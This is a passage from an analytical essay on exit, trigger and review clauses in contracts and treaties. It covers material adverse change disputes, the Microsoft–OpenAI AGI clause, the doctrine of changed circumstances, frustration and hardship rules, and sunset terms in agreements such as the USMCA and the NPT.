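If the buyer closes at $1,000 million, it loses $150 million. If it goes to court, its expected loss is four fifths of that, or $120 million, plus $10 million in costs, so it would rather settle at any price up to $980 million. The owner expects $940 million from a trial, less $10 million in costs, so it would accept anything above $930 million. If they settle at the midpoint, the price falls to $955 million. The owner then loses $45 million because the engineers left, nine times what it would have cost to keep them. Even a clause that a court would probably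 not enforce therefore gives the owner a good reason to keep them.

The luxury goods group LVMH agreed in November 2019 to buy the jeweller Tiffany for $135 a share. It tried to back out in September 2020, arguing among other things that the pandemic had materially harmed Tiffany, and Tiffany sued. They settled in October at $131.50, a reduction of 2.6 percent that saved LVMH about $425 million. The private equity firm Advent got a bigger reduction, from $33 to $29 a share, after it refused to close its purchase of the security software company Forescout.

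Parties could avoid such arguments by defining the trigger precisely, for instance as a 40 percent fall in annual profit. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, argue that a vague trigger can be worth the higher cost of litigating it, because the cost discourages buyers from making weak claims. In the example, if the company's value to the buyer had fallen only to $980 million, closing would cost the buyer $20 million. A one-in-five chance of cancelling would save it $4 million on average, less than the $10 million it would spend on the trial, so its threat to sue would not be credible. A precise trigger is cheap to prove, so a buyer that regretted the deal would use it even if profits had fallen that far by chance.

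Vague terms have other advantages. Drafting a precise term costs money in every deal, while a vague one mostly costs money in the few that end in a dispute. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, add that parties can reduce the later cost by agreeing in advance who must prove what. Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, gives further reasons for choosing a vague term, including that a precise one may reveal confidential information or leave gaps that the other side can exploit. For example, a seller that asks for a carve-out for a particular lawsuit alerts the buyer to that risk.

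Litigation costs deter buyers from making weak material adverse change claims only if the target company can withstand the delay. A target whose staff and customers leave during a year of uncertainty may accept a lower price even when it would almost certainly win in court.

In *Material Adverse Change Clauses and Acquisition Dynamics*, Denis and Macias (2013) found that material adverse events were the underlying cause of 80 percent of acquisition renegotiations and 69 percent of terminations, and that the renegotiations changed the price substantially. These percentages are shares of different totals, so they don't show whether deals more often end or change price. A termination caused by such an event also doesn't mean that the buyer won in court, since the seller may have agreed to let the buyer go. Together with the court record, the figures suggest that buyers seldom use the clause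 to leave against the seller's will, but often use the events it covers to bargain.

Denis and Macias also found that when a clause had fewer carve-outs, and so gave the buyer an easier exit, the target's shares traded further below the offer price while the deal was pending. This means investors were less sure the deal would close on the agreed terms. Buyers in these deals had also offered a higher premium over the market price. Macias's dissertation, *Risk allocation and flexibility in acquisitions*, found that deals with more carve-outs were less likely to be reopened.

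The higher premiums are consistent with Gilson and Schwartz's argument that an easier exit for buyers leads sellers to take better care of the business. But buyers would also pay more for the right to leave, and owners who know their company is sound may give up carve-outs more readily. Separating these explanations would require measuring what sellers did between signing and closing. The frequency of renegotiation fits Choi and Triantis's theory, but the theory also predicts that buyers with serious grievances do most of the renegotiating, and a count of renegotiations doesn't show which buyers had serious grievances and which were bluffing.

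### Who decides that the event has happened

Fresenius had to prove its case at trial, but the judge could examine Akorn's accounts. Other triggers depend on one party's judgment about itself. The American company Venture Global had promised to supply Shell, BP and others with LNG from its Calcasieu Pass plant in Louisiana once the plant was in commercial operation. The plant began exporting in March 2022, but Venture Global said it was still fixing equipment and did not declare commercial operation until April 2025. Meanwhile, it sold the gas to other buyers at the high prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Shell and BP brought separate arbitrations over the delay. Shell lost in August 2025 and BP won in October.

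Microsoft and OpenAI had a trigger that was even harder to check. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to use OpenAI's technology, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a milestone nobody knew how to measure. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built AGI, and that the licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft would not cover the resulting system. OpenAI could thus end much of its largest investor's benefit by announcing that it had built AGI.

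The companies added a financial test in 2023. OpenAI could declare "sufficient AGI" if its systems were capable of earning the maximum profits due to its early investors, which the press reported as $92 billion or about $100 billion. Because the systems only had to be capable of earning the money, a dispute would have been about a forecast, even though the test looks more exact than the charter's definition.

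By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure itself as a for-profit company, and the AGI trigger became part of the bargaining. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* relays press reports that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Microsoft worried about a bad-faith declaration, which it could have fought only through a long lawsuit. Some of its executives had considered the clause arbitrary and unenforceable from the start, but the company accepted it in 2019 because it was so far behind in AI.

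Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Such a declaration now mattered much less, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods (which would expire in 2030 in any case). Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, considered the panel a win for Microsoft. Only OpenAI could declare AGI, and it stood to gain from doing so early, so the panel's power to block a premature declaration was adequate protection for Microsoft. But the experts would still have had to decide what counted as AGI.

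The companies dropped the trigger six months later. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI shares revenue with it through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reads that phrase as the end of the clause. Nobody has to decide what AGI is now, but the terms also don't change if OpenAI builds it. If OpenAI builds such a system in 2027, Microsoft can use it through 2032, which is what the original clause was meant to prevent.

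## Changed circumstances in treaty and contract law

Microsoft and OpenAI could rewrite their trigger because both agreed to. If one party wants to leave and no clause covers what has happened, it must rely on general law. Most legal systems provide a contingent exit for extreme changes that the parties did not foresee. Treaty lawyers call it fundamental change of circumstances, or *rebus sic stantibus* (Latin for "things standing thus"). In contract law, the nearest equivalent is called frustration in England, impracticability in the United States, and hardship in many other systems.

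A changed-circumstances rule applies even to agreements whose parties would have refused to include it. Courts have kept it narrow for that reason, and most parties that rely on it lose.

### The conditions of Article 62

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets out how treaties begin and end. Under Article 62, a state may not use a change of circumstances to leave a treaty unless the change meets all of several conditions (text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, 1980).

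The change must be fundamental, must have happened after the states concluded the treaty, and must be one they did not foresee. The original circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, so one government's private reasons for signing are not enough. Finally, the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

A country might promise its neighbour 100 million cubic metres of water a year from a river that carries 1,000 million. If the climate shifts and the river shrinks to 150 million, the neighbour's share rises from a tenth to two thirds, and the country has a serious argument that circumstances have changed. If the river is unchanged but the country's population has doubled, the promise is harder to keep, but the obligation is the same and anyone could have foreseen the growth. India's complaints about the Indus treaty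 concern population and clean energy, so they look more like the second case.

Article 62 has two exclusions. A state cannot use it against a treaty that establishes a boundary, since neighbours could otherwise reopen a frontier whenever the balance of power shifted. Afghanistan and Morocco declared that this exclusion does not protect unequal or illegal treaties. Argentina objected to their declarations and rejected the idea that an unforeseen change could end a treaty. The second exclusion applies to a state that caused the change by breaking the treaty or any other international obligation it owed to a party, since a government could otherwise create its own grounds for leaving.

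A state that meets the conditions may suspend the treaty instead of leaving it. Either way, it must notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait three months. If another party objects, the two sides must seek a peaceful settlement. If they don't reach one within twelve months, either side can ask for conciliation by a five-member commission, whose report is not binding.

### Iceland, Hungary and Yugoslavia

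In 1961 Britain recognised Iceland's 12-mile exclusive fishing zone. In return, Iceland agreed that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) could settle disputes about any wider zone. Iceland then announced that it would extend the zone to 50 miles in September 1972, and Britain went to the court. Iceland refused to appear, but argued in letters and statements that fishing had become more intensive and that legal opinion on fishing limits had changed.

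The court accepted that Article 62 largely restates customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Vienna Convention. It still ruled by 14 votes to 1 that it could hear the case. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 2 February 1973* (1973), the changes had not altered the only obligation at issue, the duty to let the court decide. Better trawlers might be a reason for a wider zone, but the promise covered exactly that kind of dispute. The court added that it, not Iceland, had to decide whether the promise had lapsed.

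Britain won on the merits in 1974, but Iceland kept its patrol boats at sea and widened its fishing zone again, to 200 miles. British trawlers had left the zone by the end of 1976.

The International Court of Justice considered the doctrine more fully in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing environmental concerns, and in May 1992 gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute dam on its own territory and diverted the river that October.

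Hungary pointed to the fall of communism, the project's shrinking profits, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The court rejected all three arguments. The political system of 1977 was not an essential basis of the parties' consent to a treaty on energy, navigation and flood control. Profits might have fallen, but not far enough to radically transform the parties' obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty let the parties take it into account. The judges wanted to limit the plea to exceptional cases to keep treaty relations stable.

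The court also found that Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty by diverting the river. The treaty remained in force, and the court told Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken Czechoslovakia's place in the treaty, to negotiate. Hungary never built its dam at Nagymaros.

The European Court of Justice accepted a plea of changed circumstances in *Racke* (1998). The European Community had a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia that lowered tariffs and allowed either side to leave on six months' notice. When war broke out in Yugoslavia in 1991, the Community's Council of ministers suspended the tariff cuts at once. Racke, a German importer, received a bill for the full duty on Yugoslav wine and argued that the suspension was unlawful.

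The court held that peace in Yugoslavia, and institutions able to carry out the agreement, had been essential to the Community's consent, and that there was no purpose in promoting trade with a country that was breaking up. This test is looser than the ICJ's, because charging a lower tariff was no harder in 1991 than before the war. The court also applied a lenient standard of review, asking only whether the Council had made a manifest error, and held that the Vienna Convention's detailed notice procedure was not part of customary law. The Community was defending its exit in its own court, and its opponent was a wine importer rather than Yugoslavia.

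### Ukraine and the landmine ban

Ukraine joined the Ottawa Convention in 2006, but Russia has never been a party. In June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw. The convention's exit clause does not let a withdrawal take effect while the withdrawing state is at war, so the foreign ministry chose suspension instead, relying on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Parliament approved the suspension on 15 July, with 299 of the 334 members present voting in favour.

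Ukraine's Foreign Ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had given the aggressor an advantage that nobody could have foreseen when Ukraine joined the Ottawa Convention, and that the ban now restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025). In its note to parliament, the government cited two further changes. The Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against Ukraine, had failed, and Russia allegedly intended to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. The government added that Ukraine shared the convention's aims and meant to comply again once the threat had passed.

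Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) replies that the ban applies "under any circumstances". Ukraine could have foreseen a war, even if not this one, and the treaty is meant to apply in wartime. The paper also relies on Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, under which the Vienna Convention does not prejudge questions that arise from the outbreak of hostilities. The Article 73 argument may deprive Ukraine of the legal basis it named, but it does not settle what customary law allows.

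Ukraine would have more trouble meeting the conditions themselves. The circumstances had to be an essential basis of the parties' consent, and Ukraine would struggle to show that more than 160 states joined a landmine ban because of a promise made to Ukraine. The ban has also become far more burdensome for Ukraine, but the obligation itself is still the same.

In the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, writing in a personal capacity, concede that an ordinary war would not meet the test for changed circumstances. They argue that a threat to the nation's existence and the collapse of its security guarantees are much more serious, but leave open whether these meet the test. They also report that in 2016 and 2018 Ukraine raised the problem of attack by a state outside the convention and got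 no response.

The procedure was irregular too. The notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), is a single sentence that cites the Vienna Convention but no article and no reasons. Ukraine sent it on 18 July 2025 and dated the suspension from the day before, although the normal wait is three months. (The rules make an exception for special urgency, which Ukraine could plausibly have claimed.)

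On 17 October 2025, Switzerland formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention, arguing that the convention does not provide for suspension (Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention*, 2025). Other objectors included Norway, Belgium, Austria, New Zealand and Colombia, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. In December, the members' annual meeting affirmed that the convention does not allow suspension and called on Ukraine to "further engage" within it.

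Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* reports that Ukraine continues to use, produce and stockpile mines, though on a far smaller scale than Russia, and calls these the most serious violations in the convention's history. Unlike the five neighbours that withdrew, Ukraine is still a member. It had not given notice of withdrawal by August 2026 and has promised to resume its obligations. Most members regard it as fully bound, while Ukraine regards itself as temporarily released, and no court has the power to decide between them.

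### From a civil war to a coronation

English contract law did not originally excuse a party because circumstances had changed. In *Paradine v. Jane* (1647), the court held a tenant liable for three years' rent on land from which a royalist army had expelled him during the Civil War. The judges reasoned that a person who takes on a duty by contract could have written an exception into it, and that a tenant who keeps unexpected profits must also bear unexpected losses.

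*Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863) introduced an exception. Taylor had hired a London music hall for four concerts at £100 a day. The hall burned down six days before the first concert, through nobody's fault, and Taylor sued for the money he had already spent on preparations. The court excused both sides, holding that the contract contained an unwritten condition that the hall would still exist, because neither party could perform without it.

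*Krell v. Henry* (1903) went further, since performance was still possible. Henry agreed to pay £75 for the use of a flat in Pall Mall on the two days of Edward VII's coronation processions, and paid £25 in advance. The king fell ill and the processions did not take place. The Court of Appeal found that both sides had treated the processions as the foundation of the contract, so Henry did not owe the other £50. The reasoning resembles that in *Racke*, where the tariff cuts were still possible but no longer served their purpose.

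In a companion case, *Herne Bay Steam Boat v. Hutton*, Hutton had hired a boat to take passengers to see the royal naval review and cruise around the fleet. The king cancelled the review, but the fleet was still there, and Hutton had to pay. The difference between this case and *Krell* is slight, and later courts have seldom extended *Krell*. In 1956 the House of Lords held a builder to a fixed price for 78 houses that took 22 months to build instead of eight. It ruled that a contract had to become radically different, not merely more expensive, for a party to be released. In 2019 the High Court held that Brexit did not release the European Medicines Agency from a 25-year lease in London, although the agency had to move to Amsterdam.

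Courts are this strict partly because frustration ends the whole contract automatically, so a judge who sympathises with the builder cannot award part of the extra cost. Since 1943 a statute has let courts order refunds and divide some expenses, but only after the contract has ended.

### Impracticability in the United States

American law is more generous as written. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, excuses a seller if performance has become impracticable because of an event that both sides had assumed, as a basic premise of the contract, would not happen. The seller must tell the buyer promptly and fairly divide whatever it can still supply among its customers. Under the official commentary, a rise in cost alone is no excuse, nor is a rise or collapse in the market, because fixed prices exist to cover those risks.

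Courts have looked for very large changes. In 1916, before the code, the California Supreme Court excused a builder from taking gravel that lay under water and would have cost at least ten times the usual amount to extract. When the Suez Canal closed in 1956, a shipowner carrying wheat to Iran had to go around Africa, at an extra cost of about $44,000 on a $306,000 contract. A federal appeals court refused to award the shipowner any extra payment.

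*Alcoa v. Essex* (1980) is the best-known departure. In 1967 Alcoa agreed to smelt aluminium for Essex for at least 16 years. A formula drawn up with advice from the economist Alan Greenspan tied part of the price to an index of industrial prices. After the oil shock of 1973, the price of electricity rose much faster than the index, and Alcoa faced losses of more than $60 million. The trial judge found mistake, impracticability and frustration, and took the unusual step of writing a new price term rather than ending the contract. The new term guaranteed Alcoa a profit of one cent a pound, subject to the contract's price ceiling.

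Critics replied that the parties had divided the risk themselves through the formula, which included a ceiling to protect Essex but no floor to protect Alcoa. The judge took the missing floor for an oversight, though it could equally have been a concession that Essex had paid for. The parties settled during the appeal, so no higher court ruled on the new price, and American judges have rarely followed the case.

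### Judges who can change the terms

Court revision of contracts, the remedy that seemed eccentric in Pittsburgh, is ordinary in Germany. German courts began revising contracts after the First World War, when hyperinflation made debts worthless, and the legislature codified the doctrine in section 313 of the Civil Code in 2002. France resisted for much longer. In 1876 its highest civil court refused to raise an irrigation fee set in the 1560s, although the fee no longer covered the canal's upkeep. Article 1195 of the French Civil Code reversed that position in 2016. The UNIDROIT Principles, model rules from an intergovernmental institute in Rome, apply mainly when parties or arbitrators choose them.

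| Rule | When it applies | What the burdened party does first | What a court may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| English frustration | Performance becomes impossible or radically different | Nothing; the contract ends automatically | Confirm the end and divide some losses |
| US section 2-615 | An event contrary to a basic assumption makes delivery impracticable | Notifies buyers and shares out remaining goods | Excuse the seller |
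| German section 313 | The basis of the contract changes so seriously that holding a party to it is unreasonable | Demands adaptation | Adapt the contract; termination is the fallback |
| French article 1195 | An unforeseeable change makes performance excessively costly for a party that had not accepted the risk | Asks to renegotiate and keeps performing | Revise or end the contract |
| Chinese article 533 | An unforeseeable change outside ordinary commercial risk makes performance clearly unfair | Asks to renegotiate | Change or end the contract |
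| UNIDROIT hardship rules | Events outside a party's control fundamentally alter the balance of the contract | Asks promptly to renegotiate; the request does not justify stopping | Adapt or end the contract, if reasonable |

Suppose a supplier has promised parts at $100 each, and an unforeseen event raises its cost from $80 to $160 and the market price to $180. If the court enforces the contract, the supplier loses $60 on each part. If the court excuses the supplier, the buyer has to pay $80 more elsewhere. If the court can instead set a price of $130, the supplier loses $30 on each part and the buyer pays $30 more than agreed. The power to adjust the price makes relief less drastic, and perhaps easier to grant.

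It also makes the promise less certain. A buyer who relied on a price of $100 has to guess what a judge would think fair, and the supplier can use that uncertainty to press for more, much as the coal mine in Hart's example could. The French and UNIDROIT rules limit this pressure because a supplier that asks for talks has no right to stop deliveries for that reason alone.

German courts have not used the power to split every loss between the parties. The retailer KiK withheld its April 2020 rent for a shop in Chemnitz that had been closed by the first pandemic lockdown, and an appeal court cut the rent roughly in half. In January 2022 the Federal Court of Justice set that ruling aside. It accepted that a compulsory closure could justify an adjustment, but required judges to examine each tenant's actual losses, taking account of any state aid, before changing the rent.

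French law lets parties exclude article 1195, and commercial contracts often do so. But in 2023 China's Supreme People's Court declared that advance agreements to exclude article 533 are invalid. A Chinese firm therefore cannot make a fully unconditional promise, even if it would accept a lower price to be able to do so.

### Who should bear the loss

In *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (1977), Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield argued that the parties, had they discussed the risk, would have assigned it to whichever side could bear it more cheaply. A court should therefore excuse the seller if that side was the buyer, and award damages if it was the seller.

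One economic argument assigns the risk of nonperformance to the party that can prevent it for less than the expected loss. Suppose a fire at the seller's plant has a 2 percent chance of stopping delivery, which would cost the buyer $500,000. The expected loss is $10,000. If the seller can remove the danger with a $4,000 sprinkler system, it should bear the risk, because liability for damages gives it a reason to buy the system.

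If nobody can prevent the event, the risk should fall on the party that can insure against it more cheaply. That is the party that can more easily estimate the chance of the event and the size of the loss, and can then buy cover or spread the risk across other business. The buyer knows what a stopped production line would cost and might insure it for $11,000, while an insurer that knew only the seller's side might charge $15,000. Excusing the seller then saves $4,000, which the buyer and seller can share through a lower price.

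This is a better test for judges than whether an event was "foreseeable", because almost anything is foreseeable if described generally enough. It also explains why courts rarely excuse sellers when market prices rise, since sellers can often hedge against that by buying supplies in advance.

The objection is that judges cannot reliably answer the question, because they would need to know, years later, what each side could have learned, prevented and insured against when it signed. These considerations can conflict, as when the seller knows more about the chance of a fire but the buyer knows more about its consequences. In *Alcoa*, the smelter knew its electricity costs best, which suggests that it should have borne the risk, yet the judge shifted much of it to Essex. Alan Sykes argued in 1990 that excusing the seller improves on ordinary damages only under fairly special conditions, which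 courts will seldom be able to verify. Mistaken rulings make later sellers careless, and other parties may be unable to predict how a court will rule even when it rules correctly.

### Why the plea rarely succeeds

A party that can use a withdrawal or force majeure clause does not need the doctrine of changed circumstances. That leaves the doctrine for events the parties did not list, and a court may decide that by leaving an event out they accepted the risk. Parties with a strong case may also settle before judgment. A low success rate in court is therefore weak evidence of how often the doctrine changes what people do.

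In contract law, strict enforcement probably protects the credibility of commitments, because a court can make the losing party pay. A landlord can rely more safely on a 25-year lease if a change in the tenant's plans is no excuse for breaking it, and a tenant that wants more freedom can pay for a break clause. But German judges have been able to adapt contracts to changed circumstances for about a century, and German firms still sign long contracts. Setting a high threshold for adaptation seems to protect credibility more than banning it does.

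In the treaty cases, by contrast, rejecting a government's claim of changed circumstances did not make it perform. Iceland and Hungary both lost in The Hague, but Iceland got its fishing zone and Hungary did not build its dam. Ukraine is using mines against the stated view of the convention's members. The rejections still denied these governments a lawful excuse and kept the treaties formally in force, so Hungary and Slovakia had a duty to negotiate and Ukraine has obligations to return to. A looser rule might have brought more of these exits within the law, but treaty partners would then have had to worry about every change of government, market or technology, usually with no court to reject a weak claim.

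## Sunset provisions and review clauses

A sunset provision limits how long an agreement binds its parties. Parties who already expect change can use one to avoid having to show later that the change was extreme and unforeseen, as a government must when it pleads changed circumstances. A review clause obliges the parties to meet at set dates and decide whether to continue, change or extend the agreement. Many agreements include both.

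The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 international agreements registered with the United Nations. In *The Continent of International Law*, she reports that the typical agreement has an end date, as do more than 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) argues that a longer commitment is often no more serious than a shorter one. Many permanent human rights treaties are too vague to require much, while some short-term commodity agreements made governments change their behaviour a great deal.

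### Learning from the first term

Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) uses a model to explain why a limited term can make a promise easier to keep. Two governments expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how the gains will be divided until they have tried it. They can sign one long agreement, or a short one that they renegotiate into a lasting one. If the gains during the short agreement are lopsided, they correct the division before they commit for good.

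Suppose an agreement between two governments produces 10 points of benefit in each of two terms. The governments aim for 5 each, but one will get 8 and the other 2, and neither knows which. Both are cautious and would accept a certain 4.5 points in place of an even chance of 8 or 2. (This is true if their satisfaction rises with the square root of what they gain.) Renegotiating after the first term restores the even split, so it is worthwhile if each side gives up less than half a point to do it. If the likely split were 6 and 4, the same governments would give up only about 0.05 points to renegotiate, and would probably sign a single agreement covering both terms.

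The governments must also be able to tell what the agreement did. If a drought or a war abroad could equally have caused a poor result, they learn little from the first term, and renegotiating may make the division of gains worse. The model therefore predicts that limited terms will be more common where the gains are uncertain and less common where outside events obscure the results.

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found support for the prediction that governments use limited terms more when uncertainty is high and less when such terms are burdensome. In her sample, 60 percent of agreements involved high uncertainty. One group of researchers judged the uncertainty and another recorded the terms, so neither judgment could influence the other. The result shows how negotiators choose a term, but not whether governments keep limited agreements better than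 they would have kept permanent ones.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 raised and steadied coffee prices by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing harvests wanted room to expand. A limited term let both sides sign, and the agreements of 1968, 1976 and 1983 changed the quotas. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the last. The United States, which joined to prevent economic trouble in Latin America during the Cold War, would probably have refused a permanent commitment.

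The coffee quotas collapsed in 1989. Koremenos counts the end of the cartel as a success, comparing it to stopping treatment once a broken limb has healed. But coffee prices fell steeply afterwards, so although the United States no longer needed the agreement, many exporters still had the problem it was meant to solve.

### The last year

A known end date can also undermine an agreement. In the earlier tariff example, two governments keep tariffs low because a government that cheats gains 2 points once but loses 2 points in every later year. Suppose their treaty ends for good after five years. In year five, cheating leads to no later losses, so both raise tariffs. In year four, each knows that the other will raise tariffs next year whatever happens now, so neither gains by keeping tariffs low and both raise them. The same reasoning applies to the earlier years, so the governments never cooperate.

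Game theorists call this backward induction. It requires each government to be certain of the end date and certain that the other will reason the same way. In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small doubt about how the other side will reason can keep cooperation going until near the end. If each side thinks the other might cooperate until someone cheats, both gain by doing the same for most of the game. People in laboratory experiments also tend to cooperate until the last few rounds.

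An uncertain end date removes the problem more directly, because governments never know in advance which year will be the last. A government that values each year's points at six tenths of the previous year's will keep tariffs low as long as the treaty has at most a one-in-six chance of ending each year.

A renewable term can have the same effect. Suppose the governments sign for five years at a time and a government that cheats forfeits renewal. A government is then no better off cheating in the fifth year if renewal is at least 69 percent likely. But if the governments announce in year two that they won't renew, they are left with a treaty that has a known end. A refusal to renew does less damage if it comes long before the end and the parties can still reverse it.

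### The North American review clause

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in July 2020, has both a sunset provision and a review clause. During the negotiations, the first Trump administration proposed a sunset after five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026). Canada and Mexico objected that this would make investors uncertain, and the three countries settled on a 16-year term with an early review.

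Article 34.7, in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023), sets out the procedure. The agreement ends on 1 July 2036 unless all three countries extend it. On its sixth anniversary, their trade ministers review how it is working and consider any changes that a country has proposed at least a month earlier. Each head of government then states in writing whether to extend the agreement. If all three agree, it continues for another 16 years, with another review within six. If any of them does not, the ministers must hold a review every year, but the three leaders can still extend the agreement at any time before it ends. (A country can also withdraw on six months' notice.)

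One government can block an extension by doing nothing, but the agreement then remains in force for another ten years. Until it ends in 2036, the leaders can still change their minds and extend it.

The first USMCA review took place by video on 1 July 2026. Canada and Mexico supported an extension, but the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form", according to *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026), from the office of US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The law firm White & Case told companies in *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) that all the agreement's tariff preferences and investment protections still applied. The United States had already held two rounds of separate talks with Mexico, but had not begun negotiating a text with Canada.

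Canada left formal trade talks in August. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Washington had tried to limit Canada's trade deals with other countries, threatened its protections for language and culture, and insisted on steep tariffs on some vehicles (Percival's *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, 2026). Greer disputed parts of this account. The United States then imposed 50 percent tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods (Mendoza's *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, 2026), and Canada retaliated.

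In November, Canada's chief negotiator told a parliamentary committee that the United States had shown no willingness to return to fully tariff-free trade. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said her country's talks were "very far along". In early December, Greer said the three countries might reach an interim deal around that month's G20 summit, according to EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026).

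### Accountability and leverage

Robert Lighthizer, who negotiated the USMCA for the United States, defended the review as an alternative to "eternal" trade agreements that Congress never revisits. One of his officials argued that governments rarely update an agreement without political pressure. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) adds that Congress paid NAFTA little attention after approving it, but the agreement remained a target in election campaigns. By 2016 both major-party presidential candidates wanted to renegotiate it. Regular reviews would force governments to defend the agreement and repair it before opposition grew that strong.

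Brookings considers the first review a procedural success but a missed opportunity. Governments and businesses had identified rules that needed updating, such as those on digital trade and critical minerals. Public discussion instead turned to American tariffs, migration and fentanyl, which the governments could have discussed elsewhere. Brookings considers this a poor use of the clause and sees no need to redesign it. But a government that can withhold an extension with little immediate harm to itself has an obvious reason to demand something unrelated in return for granting one.

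This reason is strongest for the United States, because Canada and Mexico send most of their exports there and have more to lose if the agreement ends. Baker Pineda (2026), in *What Would an Interim U.S.-Mexico Trade Deal Actually Involve?*, warns that whatever Mexico concedes now for tariff relief could become the baseline for the whole region. In Koremenos's learning model, this problem does not arise, because governments renegotiate only to reflect what they have learned about the agreement, and their bargaining power stays the same.

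The review clause probably explains only part of this leverage. It gave the United States a date and a lawful occasion to make demands, but the pressure to meet them came from the American market and tariff laws. NAFTA had no end date, yet Trump threatened to withdraw from it, began renegotiating it in August 2017, and imposed steel and aluminium tariffs during the talks. Lighthizer later called those tariffs "critical to changing the dynamics" of the talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's background report of June 2026. The United States also imposed its August 2026 tariffs on Canada under American laws outside the USMCA.

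### What uncertainty does to investment

A carmaker that starts building a Mexican factory in 2027 and opens it in 2030 can count on only six years of the USMCA, if no country withdraws first. Brookings' *USMCA Forward 2026* (2026) reports that companies paused investment while the three governments renegotiated NAFTA. The pause is weak evidence against review clauses, since NAFTA didn't have one and the companies also faced new tariffs and threats of withdrawal.

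American trade with China provides a better measurement. Until 2001 the United States had to renew China's ordinary tariff treatment every year. It always did, but if it had refused in 2000, the average tariff on Chinese goods would have risen from about 4 percent to about 31 percent. The annual renewals ended when the United States made the treatment permanent and China joined the WTO. The economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimated in 2017 that the reduced threat of higher tariffs accounted for over a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. In their model, the threat had discouraged firms from making the investments they needed to start exporting.

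Requiring periodic renewal can therefore be expensive even if every renewal succeeds. The effect of the USMCA's reviews should be smaller, because a failed review doesn't raise tariffs immediately. That effect will be hard to isolate from the effect of uncertainty over separate American tariffs, which can change within weeks.

Reviews can also discourage investment by governments. A country that has rebuilt its industry around an agreement has more to lose if the agreement lapses, so it bargains from a weaker position at the next review. If it foresees this, it may adapt less, just as the owner in Hart's example builds the power plant at a distance from the mine. A longer term reduces the problem but leaves a lopsided bargain in place for longer.

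### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all its members except five nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent. Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to give up these weapons forever in exchange for untested promises. The compromise was a conference after 25 years at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

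Koremenos uses the NPT as her main case. When governments signed it, they didn't know who else would join, how the treaty would affect their security or whether it would hold back their civilian nuclear industries. Some also feared that it would obstruct European integration. They met every few years to review the treaty. Experience reduced many of these worries, and the one about European integration proved groundless. In May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, so a limited term led to a permanent one, as in the model.

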